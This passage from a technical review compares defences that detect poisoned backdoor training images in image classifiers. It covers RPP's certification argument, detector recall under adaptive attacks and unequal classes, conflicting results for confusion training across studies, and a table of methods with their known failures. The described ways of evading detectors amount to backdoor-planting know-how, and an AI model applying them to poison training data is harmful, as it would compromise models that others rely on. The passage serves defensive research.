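Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the target-class probability of the triggered image, and ζ is an upper limit on its score, which Lin and colleagues estimate with the threshold. p̄ₜ is the highest target-class probability for the noisy image without the trigger, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.05 and p̄ₜ = 0.1, the required length is about 2.8. A 3 × 3 patch that turns black pixels white has a length of about 5.2, which exceeds this requirement.

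This guarantee seems weaker than the word "certified" suggests. The proof's central inequality gives a minimum for the triggered image's score, and that minimum falls as the trigger gets longer. A long trigger therefore allows a low score, but guaranteeing detection would require a maximum. The proof also assumes that noise always lowers the target-class probability.

RPP found 87% to 97% of the poison across ten attacks when the large class was twice the size of the others, and 52% to 100% when it was 100 times their size. Lin and colleagues also tested two attackers who know the method. One uses a very faint trigger and compensates with a poison rate of 10%. RPP's recall against this attack was 99.7% with equal classes but 46.5% when the large class was 200 times the size of the others. The other attacker adds extra noise to a fifth of the triggered images and gives them their true labels.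 Recall against this attack fell from 90.0% to 59.7% over the same range of imbalance. Lin and colleagues call RPP robust to the second attack, but missing 40% of the poison could easily leave enough to plant a backdoor.

### How comparable the results are

All four papers tested confusion training on CIFAR-10, so the results show how much a detector's performance can vary between studies. Each cell gives recall, then the false-alarm rate.

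| Study | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Adaptive Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2,000 trusted images | 100% / 1.0% | 100% / 1.6% | 96.5% / 0.3% | 96.2% / 3.5% |
| Pan and colleagues, 1,000 trusted images | 99.0% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 4.5% | 95.8% / 2.6% | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, 300 trusted images | 95.2% / 4.0% | 100% / 1.0% | 96.8% / 3.2% | 0% / 5.6% |
| Lin and colleagues, one class twice as large | 75.1% / 12.6% | 84.3% / 10.2% | 92.5% / 15.7% | 77.2% / 8.5% |

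Confusion training had a recall of 96.2% against adaptive Blend in one study and zero in another. The number of trusted images does not explain the difference, because Qi and colleagues still found 92.7% of the poison with 250 trusted images. The poison rate is also an unlikely cause, since the method worked at most rates between 0.1% and 10% in their tests. The remaining explanations are differences in tuning or in how the researchers built the attack. Pan and colleagues report that the method is very sensitive to tuning. Results also conflict for older detectors such as activation clustering, which found 94.8% of WaNet poison in Qi and colleagues' tests but 8.3% in Pan and colleagues' tests.

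The 2025 review by Abad and colleagues shows that such problems are widespread. It covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Most papers tested no more than five attacks, usually including BadNets and Blend. By the review's count, the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Poison rates of 1% and 5% were the most common, but there was no agreed standard. Only about 5% of papers reported running time, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

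The 58% of defences tested in some way against an adaptive attacker are also hard to compare, because each attack targets a different defence, and one designed for RPP, for example, is a poor test of SCR.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on 15 defences, with five attacks, four types of network and three datasets. The rankings depended strongly on the dataset. PDB kept about 99% accuracy on MNIST with an attack success rate below 10%, but failed completely on ImageNet. Metasift stopped nearly all attacks on ImageNet while keeping accuracy at 66% to 80%, but left CIFAR-100 models with an average accuracy of only about 12%. When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a difference of a few percentage points between two papers is weak evidence that one defence is better.

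Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings, which probably made some look worse than they are. They tested only on images and did not include A-ABL or composite adversarial training. But the review's criticisms also apply to the evidence for robustness-based detection. Manoj and Blum used only MNIST, and most of the A-ABL results come from a poison rate of 10%, while the higher of the two usual rates is 5%.

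Larger differences can still be informative. In the BadNets test with a 10% poison rate, A-ABL wrongly removed about 8.6% of the clean images. At a 1% poison rate, the same false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 10%, compared with 49% for SCR. A defender with 300 trusted labelled images would probably do better with SCR, at least when there is only one target class. A-ABL's advantage is that it needs no trusted images.

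The table compares the main ways of flagging individual images. The last column lists failures that researchers have measured and limits that follow from a method's assumptions.

| Method | What marks an image as suspicious | Trusted clean data | Known failures and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High robust loss | A robust network fails to fit its label | None for ranking, but some to learn what loss is normal | True labels, large patches, false alarms on hard clean images |
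| A-ABL, first stage | An ordinary network's answer resists a small perturbation | None | Blend, WaNet and SSBA; many false alarms when poison is rare |
| Spectral signatures | Its activations are outliers within the class | None, but an estimate of the amount of poison | Rare poison, adaptive Blend and patch attacks, true labels with a robust network |
| Activation clustering | Its activations fall into a suspicious group within the class | None | Adaptive Blend and patch attacks, true labels with a robust network |
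| Confusion training | A network still fits its label after training on randomly labelled trusted images | 250 to 2,000 images, labels optional | Narcissus, very high poison rates, very unequal classes, some network types |
| ASSET | It has a high loss after training with opposed objectives | About 1,000 images, no labels | Very unequal classes, more false alarms under WaNet |
| SCR | Its features differ from trusted ones in the same direction as many others in its class | About 30 labelled images per class | Assumes one target class, can discard much of that class |
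| RPP | Its predicted probabilities barely change under random noise | About 100 images | False alarms above the stated limit, missed poison when classes are very unequal |
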